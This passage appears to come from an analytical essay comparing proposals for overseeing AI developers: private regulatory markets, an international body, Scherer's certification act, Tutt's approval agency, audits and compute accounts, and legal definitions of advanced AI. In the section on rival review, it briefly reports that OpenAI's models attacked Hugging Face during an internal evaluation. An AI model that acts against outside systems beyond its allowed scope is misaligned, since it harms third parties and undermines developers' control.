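In December 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Hadfield finished a proposal for a "regulatory market", in which private regulators would do the checking instead of manufacturers or civil servants. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and it requires every company in the field to hire one. Each regulator decides how to reach the target. For example, it might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. Companies can switch regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency, but the government revokes the licence of any regulator that lets standards slip.

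The attraction for the government is that it might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The regulators could pay salaries that attract engineers, and a company might trust them with data it would not give to officials.

The weakness is that companies choose and pay the people who inspect them. Clark and Hadfield discussed this problem at length, using the example of credit rating agencies, which are independent of the businesses whose bonds they rate but are paid by them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave top grades to securities that soon became almost worthless. One agency, Standard & Poor's, recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators may compete by lowering their standards unless the government supervises them closely. That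 supervision requires public officials with money and expertise, and the market was proposed partly because governments lacked such officials.

They also had more encouraging examples, such as the auditing of factories that make medical devices. Five countries accept a single private audit of these factories, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, although it was too early to know whether devices had become safer.

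Thousands of companies make medical devices, but only a few were seriously competing to build general AI in 2020. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. Their proposal is therefore better suited to the many businesses that make narrow AI than to the few laboratories that worried Musk most.

Hadfield and Clark restated the idea in a law journal article, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), after Clark had co-founded Anthropic. They argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough, and that leaving the job to industry standards bodies lets private organisations make political choices. For example, one international standard for managing AI requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness and assess itself against them, but leaves the technical detail to the business. They also say regulatory markets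 will not work everywhere.

### An international body

Musk's answer, "Both," left open what a global regulator would do alongside national ones. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist in Kentucky, had already suggested how one might work when they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. They revised the plan in May 2020.

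*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes that the organisation start small. A neutral country would host it, and it would publish non-binding standards and guidelines to help governments write compatible national laws. Binding agreements might follow once countries understood the subject better, much as an informal arrangement on tariffs grew into the World Trade Organization.

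Erdélyi and Goldsmith chose a weak body because they doubted that governments would accept a strong one. Military AI touches on national security, and states seldom share information about technologies that could shift the balance of power. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought strong collective enforcement would probably be essential in the long run, since countries would be tempted to cheat and cheating would be hard to detect, but they saw no prospect of agreement on it at the start. In its early years, the organisation would have known only what governments chose to tell it about their developers, and it could not have stopped a foreign laboratory from racing ahead.

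By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less sure that the world needed a new organisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had opened an AI policy observatory that February. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was drafting standards on AI ethics, and France and Canada were setting up a Global Partnership on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought any of these might take on the role, though the OECD would first have to find a way to represent non-members, including China, the most important country for the race argument.

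Clark and Hadfield's proposal needs no treaty. Several governments could license the same private regulator, which would inspect a company for all of them, as the medical device auditors do. This might work among allies, but the United States and China seem unlikely to license the same firm to inspect their leading laboratories.

### Access to developers in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government oversight of unreleased AI models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do, much as Altman had suggested in 2015. The company called this a short-term step that it did not expect to become standard.

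In practice the arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a law, so "regularly" should be treated with some caution. But if the claim is right, the government has gone from insight to oversight without writing the rules that Musk wanted in between. That would leave developers unable to prepare for the government's tests, and outsiders unable to tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

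Outside evaluators working inside a company could learn much more than officials do from a preview. In September 2026, Amodei promised them employee-level access, and Altman pledged to match it. That is far more access than Musk's committee could have expected in 2018, but it depends on the companies' consent, which they can withdraw.

Findings that would help the public judge a developer could also reveal trade secrets to its competitors. That is a good reason to have someone in government who can read them in confidence. ARI's plan would require developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research.

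The plan would also put government examiners inside the few largest developers, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of big banks. Accredited private firms could take over some of the work later, but ARI sees no healthy market for such firms today. In the final phase, each developer would choose one private examiner for each type of risk and the government would assign another. This would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient examiner, which is the main danger in Clark and Hadfield's design.

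### Musk's case for review by rivals

By July 2026 Musk had changed his position and wanted the leading AI companies, not a government agency, to do the checking. He told *The Economist* that they should talk every few weeks about safety and security, and give one another a week or two with new models before release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. The government would step in only if a company had flagged a security problem and the developer was not dealing with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk wanted this to start immediately.

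His reason was that an official who lacked deep technical understanding and did not work at the frontier would find it "quite difficult" to know whether a model should be released. This is a real problem, and Clark and Hadfield had raised it in 2019. Rival engineers would understand a new model better than most officials and would have a motive to look hard for faults.

Musk had once argued against this himself. When Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job, Musk replied that industry was more likely to capture an industry body than a government one. He said somebody has to tell "Facebook, or Google or Tesla" whether what they are doing is acceptable, or else "the inmates are running the asylum". Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* printed the exchange.

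His plan would also be hard to carry out because companies are especially reluctant to show unreleased models to competitors. Six large companies already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but they do not share unreleased models, and Musk's own AI company, xAI, is not a member. A review a week or two before release may also come too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which such a review might never examine.

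The government can deal with a lack of expertise by hiring engineers or paying outside evaluators, as ARI proposes. The conflict of interest is harder to remove. A company reviewing a rival's model gains by delaying it, but also has a reason to be lenient, because the rival will soon review that company's model.

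## What developers would have had to do

The fullest draft of developers' duties available to Musk in 2020 was the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, proposed in a law journal article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Scherer had put a first version online in May 2015, almost five years before Musk's message. He quoted Musk's 2014 remark that there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", but Musk did not endorse the draft.

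Scherer's agency would have offered developers a safety certificate, and the law would have imposed higher costs on those who did without one. The agency could not have banned anything. Musk might have found this too weak, and Scherer thought that people who shared Musk's view of the danger might favour stricter oversight. In November 2017 Musk tweeted, "Got to regulate AI/robotics like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars" (quoted in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

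### The route to a certificate

Congress would set the purpose of the act, which was to make AI safe, secure, controllable by humans and aligned with human interests. It would leave most of the rest to a new independent agency, whose board would write the rules and whose staff of AI specialists would decide which systems met them.

A developer would start by testing its system in a closed environment. Scherer suggested that the agency might forbid tests on networked computers, robots, and anything else that lets a program handle physical objects, such as a 3D printer. A developer that followed the rules would not face the heavy liability that the act imposed for uncertified AI.

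These limits would have caused problems for both companies in Musk's exchange. Tesla could have tested driving software in simulation, but would probably have lost its protection once it tested on a road, because a self-driving car is a kind of robot. OpenAI trained its largest models on clusters of linked computers, so the agency would have had to distinguish clusters connected to the internet from those that were not.

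After testing, the developer would apply to the agency and hand over:

- the complete source code
- a description of every hardware and software environment in which it had tested the system
- the results of those tests
- any other information that bore on safety.

The behaviour of a system like GPT-2 depends on its trained parameters, so its source code reveals much less than a conventional program's does. The agency would also have needed the parameters, which it could have requested under the last item, for the next step, in which its own staff would test the system. They would have judged it against published standards, which might have covered the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control.

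The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings or make it depend on certain safety procedures. A developer with a certificate for road vehicles that wanted to put the same system into aircraft would have to apply again, though on a faster track. New versions would also get a shorter review, which Scherer modelled on the one for generic drugs. That comparison is weak because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, while a new version of an AI system includes changes by the developer. A quick check for similarity would have been the wrong test for GPT-3, given how much larger it was than GPT-2.

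Scherer also wanted customers to receive the system that the agency had examined. A developer would lose its protection if it sold to a distributor or retailer without a licence forbidding changes. If somebody changed the system anyway and it caused harm, a judge would decide at what point it had departed from the certified version. The firms responsible for it after that point would lose their protection. Scherer had no rule for a system that keeps learning after it is sold, although he explained earlier in the article why nobody can predict how such a system will behave.

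The act would have presumptively exempted programs already in commercial operation twelve months before it became law, although the agency could have set up a separate review for any that looked dangerous. If Congress had passed the act in February 2021, the exemption would have covered the version of Autopilot on the road at the time of Musk's message.

### How liability would have pushed developers to apply

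Certification was voluntary, but the act encouraged it by changing what an injured person had to prove in court. If the system was certified, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that someone had been careless in designing, making or operating it. If it was uncertified, liability would be strict, so the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm. Liability for uncertified systems would also be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one firm involved in developing, distributing, selling or operating the system. That firm could then try to recover the others' shares.

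In an invented example, a driving system causes an accident with $10 million of harm, and victims could prove negligence in 30% of such cases. The expected liability is $3 million (0.3 × $10 million) with a certificate and the full $10 million without one, so the certificate saves $7 million per accident, before legal costs.

How much a developer would pay for that saving depends on how likely it thinks an accident is. If it expects one such accident over the life of the product, it should be willing to spend up to $7 million on getting certified, but if it puts the chance at 10%, it should spend no more than $700,000. Developers that already worry about their systems therefore have the strongest reason to apply. Overconfident developers, which most need an outside check, have much less reason to do so.

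The certificate also reduces a developer's incentive to take further care. Suppose an extra sensor would cost $500,000 and lower the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. It would be worth buying for an uncertified developer, which would save an expected $1 million, but a certified developer would save only $300,000 and so would have no financial reason to buy it unless leaving it out would help a victim prove negligence. The agency's tests would have to be good enough to make up for this weaker incentive.

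Now suppose that the system has no certificate, and that the developer and the car maker have both gone bankrupt. The only solvent firm is a small company that supplied a camera, and a court finds it 5% responsible. Its share of the $10 million in damages is $500,000, but the victim can collect the full amount from it. The supplier has a right to recover the other $9.5 million from the developer and the car maker, but they have no money.

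This is harsh on the supplier, but Scherer wanted the firms that deal with a developer to have a reason to look closely at uncertified systems. A supplier that saw the danger would refuse to sell to an uncertified developer or would insist that it carry insurance. The rule is harder to defend when it applies to people who give software away. Scherer described scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which users, some of them anonymous, had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. A volunteer cannot vet every company that might use a few lines of her code, and Scherer's draft does not expressly exempt volunteers.

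The act would create a public fund, financed by the agency's fees or by Congress, to compensate victims of certified systems but not uncertified ones. The fund would pay only if every firm involved in developing or operating the system was insolvent. If the system in the camera example were certified, the victim might prove that the bankrupt developer had been negligent and the supplier had not. Read literally, the act would then give her nothing from the fund, because the supplier was still in business. Congress could easily have corrected this by opening the fund whenever the negligent firms could not pay.

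### Systems that nobody had put on sale

Scherer thought the agency might also forbid tests on systems above "a certain threshold of computational power", though he gave no figure. This was an early version of the idea that computing power can identify the AI that needs the most care. His threshold applied to the machine running the test, whereas thresholds in later laws usually apply to the total computation used to train a model.

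The threshold could have left the agency knowing least about the most powerful systems. An application for a certificate had to include results from tests that followed the agency's rules. If a system was too big to run on a permitted machine, its developer could never have produced those results or obtained a certificate. The developer could still have sold the system and accepted strict liability.

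The act's main duties began with commercial sale or use, which is a more serious gap given what Musk wanted. In Scherer's summary, the act applies strict liability to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use". A later passage refers more broadly to companies that "develop, sell, or operate" uncertified AI, which might include a laboratory whose system did damage before release. Even then, the laboratory would not have had to tell the agency that the project existed, and the agency could not have stopped it. OpenAI could have trained GPT-3 without filing anything. The narrower wording might not have covered GPT-2 at all, because OpenAI gave it away.

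So the act would have influenced development mainly through the threat of later lawsuits. That threat is a real incentive for a company that expects to have customers, but it falls well short of regulating "all orgs developing advanced AI".

### Tutt's approval agency

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed an agency whose approval developers would need before selling or distributing the most dangerous systems. Scherer had not proposed giving an agency this power. Andrew Tutt worked at the US Department of Justice but wrote in a personal capacity.

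He expected most software to escape scrutiny. His sample scale has five types, ranging from programs that follow fixed instructions, through "black boxes" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, to systems that can repeatedly improve themselves. Under the lighter rules for the more worrying types, an outside organisation might certify the code or the training data, so that both stayed secret. Or the developer might publish a plain description of how the system works, how well it works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies describe their business to investors. Under the heavier rules, the developer would have to disclose technical details, even trade secrets, or prove in trials that the system was safe and effective for its intended use.

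Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car would have required such trials to show fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles, each with 95% confidence. He based these figures on American roads in 2012.

The standard would be hard to meet, because ruling out a rate of 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take about 265 million miles without one. This assumes that fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady rate. If the true rate is 1.13, the chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a fatal accident is e^(−1.13*n*), which falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 2.65. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance, and one fatal accident on the way would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles.

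No company could do that before selling its first car. The injury standard is far easier to test, since fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A sensible agency would probably have relied on injuries and simulations at first, and collected data on deaths once the cars were in use. Tutt also allowed for conditional approval, so the agency might, for example, approve a cruise-control system for highways only and punish anyone who marketed it for other roads.

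His approach fits general systems less well. He also suggested standards for programs that trade shares and programs that screen job applicants, each of which has a known task and something to measure. GPT-2 had no particular intended use, so an agency would have struggled to say what "safe and effective" meant for it.

Tutt drew much of his case from the FDA's history. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial medicine that it had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, so the next year Congress required review before sale. The new law still let doctors give patients any untested drug, as long as they called it an experiment. The American maker of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, handed out tens of thousands of doses this way before it applied for approval. This is a good argument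 for Scherer's closed test environment, because without one a developer could release a system to thousands of users and call it a test.

### Audits, incident reports and compute accounts

Two months after Musk's message, a large group of researchers from OpenAI, other companies and several universities published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), in which they examined how outsiders could check what developers say about their own systems. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but the public had little means of telling whether any of them followed their own. The researchers made ten recommendations. None was written as a legal duty, but a legislature could have made several of them mandatory.

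**Audits.** An independent auditor would get secure access to a developer's confidential information and check its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Nobody had settled how to audit an AI system, so the recommendation was only for a task force to study how to do so and who should pay. To give auditors something to examine, developers of safety-critical systems would keep an "audit trail", a log of the steps they took in designing, testing and running the system, modeled on an airliner's flight recorder.

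**Incident reports.** Brundage and colleagues suggested that developers report harmful or unexpected behaviour by their AI systems to a neutral third party, which would remove the developers' names before sharing the details. Others could then learn from a failure without embarrassing the developer that reported it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body with members from industry and civil society, had begun a public database of incidents, but volunteers and contractors were filling it with information that was already public.

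**Compute accounts.** At least one laboratory would measure in detail how much computing power a single project had used, to see whether others could do the same. An auditor could then compare the total with what the company owned or rented. If a laboratory had enough machines for ten projects of a given size and reported six, the auditor would know to ask about the rest. The measurement is difficult because computers do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a simple count of operations gives an 8-bit calculation the same weight as a much more demanding 64-bit one.

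The table compares what a developer would have handed over under each proposal.

| Proposal | What the developer hands over | Who receives it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer: certificate | Source code, test environments and results | The new agency | No, but uncertified systems face strict liability |
| Tutt: approval | Trial evidence of safety and effectiveness | The new agency | Yes, before sale of the most dangerous systems |
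| Tutt: lighter disclosure | A plain description of the system, or its code or training data | The public, or an outside certifier | Yes, for the types the agency selects |
| Brundage and colleagues: audit | Confidential records, including logs | An independent auditor | No |
| Brundage and colleagues: incidents | Accounts of harmful or unexpected behaviour | A neutral third party | No |
| Brundage and colleagues: compute | Computing power used on a project | Other researchers, and potentially auditors | No |

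Of these, the compute account best suited Musk's purpose, though it looks the least important. It could have revealed a large project while the developer was still working on it, whereas a certificate or an approval would normally come up only when there was something to sell. Adding compulsory compute accounts to Scherer's act would have closed part of the act's biggest gap.

### Objections to certification and disclosure

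Scherer saw that his proposed agency might not find the experts it needed. When a technology is new, the people developing it may be the only ones who can judge its risks, and private companies will pay a premium to hire them. The leading approach to AI research had also changed several times in sixty years, so staff who understood one generation of systems might judge the next one poorly.

One reply is that a regulator can start without the knowledge and make companies produce it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that we knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Connor Dunlop similarly said in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that approval before sale helps narrow the gap between what developers know and what regulators know. This is persuasive over decades, but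 in its first years the agency would have had to judge evidence that companies had chosen and that few officials could interpret. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification", in which developers satisfy the form of the rules and little else.

Without an expert agency, judges and juries would decide after each accident whether a system had been safe enough, relying on witnesses the two sides had picked and paid. Scherer thought an agency's specialists would be harder to fool, and he was probably right, even if they were not the best in the field.

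He left the standards for certification to the agency. In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a developer denied a certificate would have a better chance of persuading a court that the agency had misread the act. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* recommends that Congress spell out a new agency's powers for this reason.

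Developers would also object to giving up their secrets, and they would have a stronger case against Scherer's demand for complete source code than against Hadfield's register. If the agency also held a copy of the trained model, a thief could take the product itself. The agency could reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues discussed a technical alternative, the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data and programs even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. In one experiment, training a small image-recognition model inside an enclave took only about 5% longer per pass through the data, with slightly lower accuracy. But enclaves existed only for general-purpose chips, and developers trained the largest models on specialised ones, so in 2020 an agency would have had to rely mostly on physical security and confidentiality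 law.

Sacks's point about fixed costs also applies to certification, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that big firms can survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Scherer's certificate was not required for selling a system, but the freedom to go without it would have been worth most to big firms. A company with billions in revenue could skip the process and pay $10 million when an accident happened, just as, according to AI Now, rich technology firms treat fines as a budget item. A start-up could not, and its suppliers might refuse to deal with it until it had a certificate. The draft's voluntary certification could therefore have been close to compulsory for a firm of ten people. Reduced fees and a simple route for low-risk systems would have helped, and Tutt's scale has an advantage here because it leaves most software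 alone.

Large companies might also gain influence over the agency, especially if it depended on their fees. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how to spend those fees. Scherer would have let fees pay for his compensation fund. Funding the agency through Congress would have been safer, as long as Congress kept providing the money.

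A certificate can also give a company too much protection from lawsuits. Tschider (2021) writes that the Supreme Court has interpreted federal medical device law to nearly rule out liability claims, because the FDA's review is supposed to be comprehensive. Scherer avoided this by still allowing negligence claims. That was a wise choice given how little anyone knew about testing AI, because the courts could still respond if the agency missed something.

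Askell and colleagues raised the most damaging objection for anyone who shares Musk's fears. They argued that lawsuits deter little when a disaster would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Making suppliers and operators liable too would bring in more money, but not enough. Scherer conceded much of this, writing that rules applied after the event might be ineffective against a catastrophic risk, and that if AI really posed one, a system like the FDA's "might be necessary".

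He also mentioned compulsory insurance as an alternative. This would help somewhat, because insurers have a reason to demand precautions before covering a system. But insurers have limited assets too, and would either cap their payouts or refuse to cover the worst cases.

Tutt's agency would do better, since it could block a system before anyone was hurt. But a developer would seek its approval before sale, after building the system, which would be too late if a self-improving system were dangerous in the laboratory. To prevent what Musk feared, a law would have had to require permission to train such a system, and neither Scherer nor Tutt drafted one.

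## Deciding which systems count as advanced AI

A law requiring permission to train advanced AI would have to define "advanced AI", because developers need to know before they start work whether they must apply. Musk never defined the term, and his statements suggest different definitions.

According to Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk*, Musk feared superintelligence in 2018 but thought narrow AI threatened at most a few jobs. Yet the agency he proposed in 2019 would have overseen "anything related to AI", and in 2020 he included Tesla among the companies that should be regulated, though its driving software was narrow AI.

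A law based on the 2018 remark would have covered only laboratories trying to build a superintelligence, since nobody had one, while a law based on the 2019 remark would have covered a supermarket that uses machine learning to forecast its milk sales. The scope of the 2020 message depends on why Musk included Tesla. If driving software counted as advanced AI, X-ray software and warehouse robots probably did too. If he was thinking of what Tesla might build next, the test is a company's resources, and Amazon and Apple would meet it as easily. If he only meant that he wanted no exemption, the message doesn't show whether Tesla developed advanced AI at all.

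### Schuett's requirements for a legal definition

Five months before Musk's message, Jonas Schuett, then at Goethe University Frankfurt, set out how legislators could approach the problem in *A Legal Definition of AI* (2019). He divided the scope of a law into four dimensions: what it covers, who must obey it, where it applies and when. Musk's "all orgs" specifies who must obey, although it leaves out people working alone. His answer "Both", about national and global rules, partly settles where the rules would apply. He did not mention when they would apply, which matters for systems already on the market. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the law covers, because "advanced AI", unlike "developing", has no reasonably clear meaning.

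Schuett then listed what a good legal definition has to achieve:

- It does not cover cases that the law has no reason to regulate (over-inclusiveness).
- It does not miss cases that the law ought to regulate (under-inclusiveness).
- It is precise, so that a system either meets it or does not.
- It is "comprehensive", by which Schuett meant that people without expert knowledge can understand it.
- It is practicable, so that companies and courts can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have.
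- It is permanent, so that legislators do not have to keep rewriting it.

Schuett treated avoiding over- and under-inclusiveness as one requirement. He regarded practicability and permanence as good practice, but the other requirements bind legislators in at least some jurisdictions. EU law forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a criminal statute is invalid if people "of common intelligence must guess at its meaning". A defence lawyer could easily have challenged a criminal penalty for training "advanced AI" without a licence on that ground.

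Schuett tested three well-known definitions of AI, and all failed on inclusiveness and precision. John McCarthy, who coined the term in 1955, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which would include even a calculator. His definition also replaces one vague word with another, a criticism Scherer had made in 2016. The standard textbook definition, an agent that selects the action expected to maximise some measure of performance, is almost as broad. It is also hard to apply, because no system always picks the best action and the definition sets no threshold for how often a system must do so to count as intelligent.

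In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The test is too narrow because it leaves out self-driving cars, which do not hold conversations. A court could hardly stage it in every case, and the results are open to dispute. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman supposedly passed, but most AI researchers did not accept the claim.

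Schuett concluded that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law. He argued that they should instead decide which risk they want to reduce, find the property of a system that causes it, and define that property. The property might be a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards), a use (such as medical diagnosis) or a capability (such as physically acting on the world). The table shows his verdict on each option when used alone.

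| | Covers the right cases | Precise | Understandable | Practicable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term "AI" | No | No | Debatable | Debatable | Yes |
| Technical approach | No | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Unknown |
| Use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Capability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Definitions based on a system's use work best, although new uses will keep appearing. Definitions based on capabilities stay current longer but are poor at separating systems by risk, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both act on the physical world. Schuett therefore recommended combining two to four elements in a definition, which might cover, for example, software that diagnoses disease and learned to do so from data. He also suggested using different definitions in different parts of the same law, with a broad one for who is covered and narrower ones for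 who has heavier duties.

Schuett argued that a law covering every industry and every technology cannot define its scope by uses or technical approaches. It can refer only to "AI" and to capabilities, and Schuett argued that definitions built from those two will always cover too much. Musk's proposal to regulate "all orgs developing advanced AI" describes such a law, so this objection applies to it.

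The argument that a definition covers too much is convincing when the law imposes heavy duties, but weaker when the duties are light. If the law is meant to find out who is building what, as Musk usually proposed for the first stage, a broad definition does little harm, because a firm with a harmless product would only have to fill in a short form. Requiring the same firm to prove its product safe before sale would be disproportionate. Schuett's advice to vary the definition within one law would allow a broad definition for the first duty and a narrower one for the second.

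The word "advanced" is harder to define than "AI" alone because it compares a system with others of its time. GPT-2 was advanced at the time of Musk's message but looked ordinary once GPT-3 appeared a few months later. A list of advanced systems drawn up one year would therefore need revision the next. To keep definitions from becoming outdated, Schuett proposed putting broad wording in the statute and letting officials update the details.

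### Three definitions and four systems

Legislators who acted on Musk's February 2020 message could have copied either of two official definitions of AI. Congress wrote one into the annual defence act in August 2018. It lists five kinds of AI, and a system has to fit only one of them. They include systems that learn from data and improve, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or communication, and neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections.

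The OECD published a definition of an AI system in May 2019. It covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment.

A legislator could instead have written a capability test that counted a system as advanced if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not specifically trained to do.

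The table applies the three definitions to four systems of the time. The second-to-last column shows whether the law should cover each system if its purpose is to stop people losing control of AI, which was Musk's main fear. The last column shows whether it should if its purpose is to protect the public from physical harm.

| System | Defence act | OECD | Capability test | Relevant to loss of control? | Relevant to physical safety? |
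|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driver-assistance network | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3, a language model of 2020 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Perhaps |
| Credit-scoring model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Both official definitions cover everything in the table. A chess program meets the defence act's definition because it plans, and the OECD's because each move is a decision that changes a virtual board. A credit-scoring model may be a formula with a dozen numbers fitted to old loan records, but it meets both definitions because it learns from data and its predictions affect real people. Tesla's Autopilot met the defence act's definition because it relied on neural networks. It would have qualified even if Tesla had shown that a supervised product was not one of the systems the act describes as working in unpredictable conditions "without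 significant human oversight".

GPT-3 is the least certain case under the OECD's wording, which did not mention writing. A lawyer could have argued that a program that produces text makes no recommendation or decision. Someone could reply that GPT-3 does make predictions, because it writes by predicting the next word, but a definition should not depend on such a technicality. The OECD added "content" to its list of outputs in 2023.

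The capability test is much better suited to preventing loss of control, since GPT-3 is the only system in the table that meets it. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer general-knowledge questions and do simple sums, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. But all of these tasks involve text, so OpenAI could have denied that they amount to a "wide range". A usable law would need a list of tasks and a pass mark. The test also excludes the only system in the table that could run someone over, which is a serious gap if the purpose is physical safety.

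None of the three definitions produces the list that Musk's message seems to call for, which includes OpenAI and Tesla but not the chess enthusiast or the bank. Following Schuett's advice, a drafter could combine elements so that the law covers both systems that pass the capability test and any neural network that steers or brakes a road vehicle. This would classify all four correctly, but only because it names road vehicles. The law would apply two unrelated tests, covering OpenAI because its models are general and Tesla because its cars can crash. Covering another narrow system that caused concern, such as a program that designs poisons, would require an amendment.

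Even a definition that names self-driving cars needs careful wording. Schuett's sample definition covers "highly and fully automated" systems, which keep driving safely even if the person inside ignores a request to take over. It would have left out Autopilot, which needed constant supervision. His sample definition of automated decision-making, taken from European data protection guidance, requires that no human be involved, so it might have left out Autopilot too. Another sample element covers decisions that significantly affect a person's finances, which would include the credit model but not Autopilot.

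### Who was trying to build general AI

A law could avoid some of these problems by looking at what developers are trying to build. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research organisation, had already tried to count the projects aiming at general AI. It published its first count in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). It repeated the count in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), collecting most of the data between June and September 2020, a few months after Musk's message.

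They searched research papers, project websites, news articles, a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post. They relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they treated their totals as minimums.

The count rose from 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017 to 72 projects in 37 countries in 2020. Nearly all of the increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then.

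Most of the 72 projects were tiny. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 people or more: OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic projects in Lausanne simulating the brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers might do well to focus on the larger projects. That would have made a regulator's job manageable, but size alone would have been a poor guide, since neither brain simulation produced general AI.

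The survey also gives some support to Musk's wish for outside oversight. Eighteen projects had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue but had no such work, and four dismissed it. The researchers found no public position on safety for the other 38, though some of those may have been working on it in private.

Companies ran 45 of the projects in the survey, and almost all of these companies were technology firms. Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft and Facebook each had one project. The closest to an industrial project was Uber AI Labs, Uber's research division. The survey included it because Uber had bought a start-up founded on one scientist's ideas about general AI, not because of Uber's cars. Uber had closed the division by the time the survey came out. Toyota, Panasonic and Toshiba appear only as supporters of a non-profit project in Tokyo, so a law on developers would have covered that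 project but not the three companies.

Tesla is neither on the list nor among the 69 other projects that the researchers considered and excluded. They did consider Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and found no connection with general AI. Tesla's absence is fair evidence that it was not publicly trying to build general AI in 2020, but it shows little about what its engineers could have built. The survey excluded groups working on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) unless they had declared general AI as their aim, as OpenAI and DeepMind had, because there were too many to examine individually. It would therefore have left out a carmaker with equally good engineers but no such aim.

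The main weakness of a legal test based on aims is that a company could escape it by removing its stated aim from its website. The researchers found no general AI project at seven large technology companies, including Apple, which they noted had a reputation for secrecy. The test would also cover people who pose no danger. The researchers found another 39 projects that advertised general AI but showed little sign of working on it, perhaps because the phrase attracts attention. Seven of the 72 active projects belonged to no institution, so a rule for "all orgs" might not have covered them, even though some published their code for anyone to use.

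A company's stated aims still give regulators one reason to ask questions. If a company tells investors it is building a machine as capable as a person, it has little basis for objecting when a regulator asks for details.

### Narrow systems that become more general

A system can cross the line between narrow AI, such as driving software, and general AI, such as language models. GPT-2's training task, predicting text, was as narrow as a chess program's, but doing it well enough turned out to require some ability at translation, arithmetic and much else. A law that defined narrow AI by the task a system is trained to do would have exempted the line of research that led to today's most capable models.

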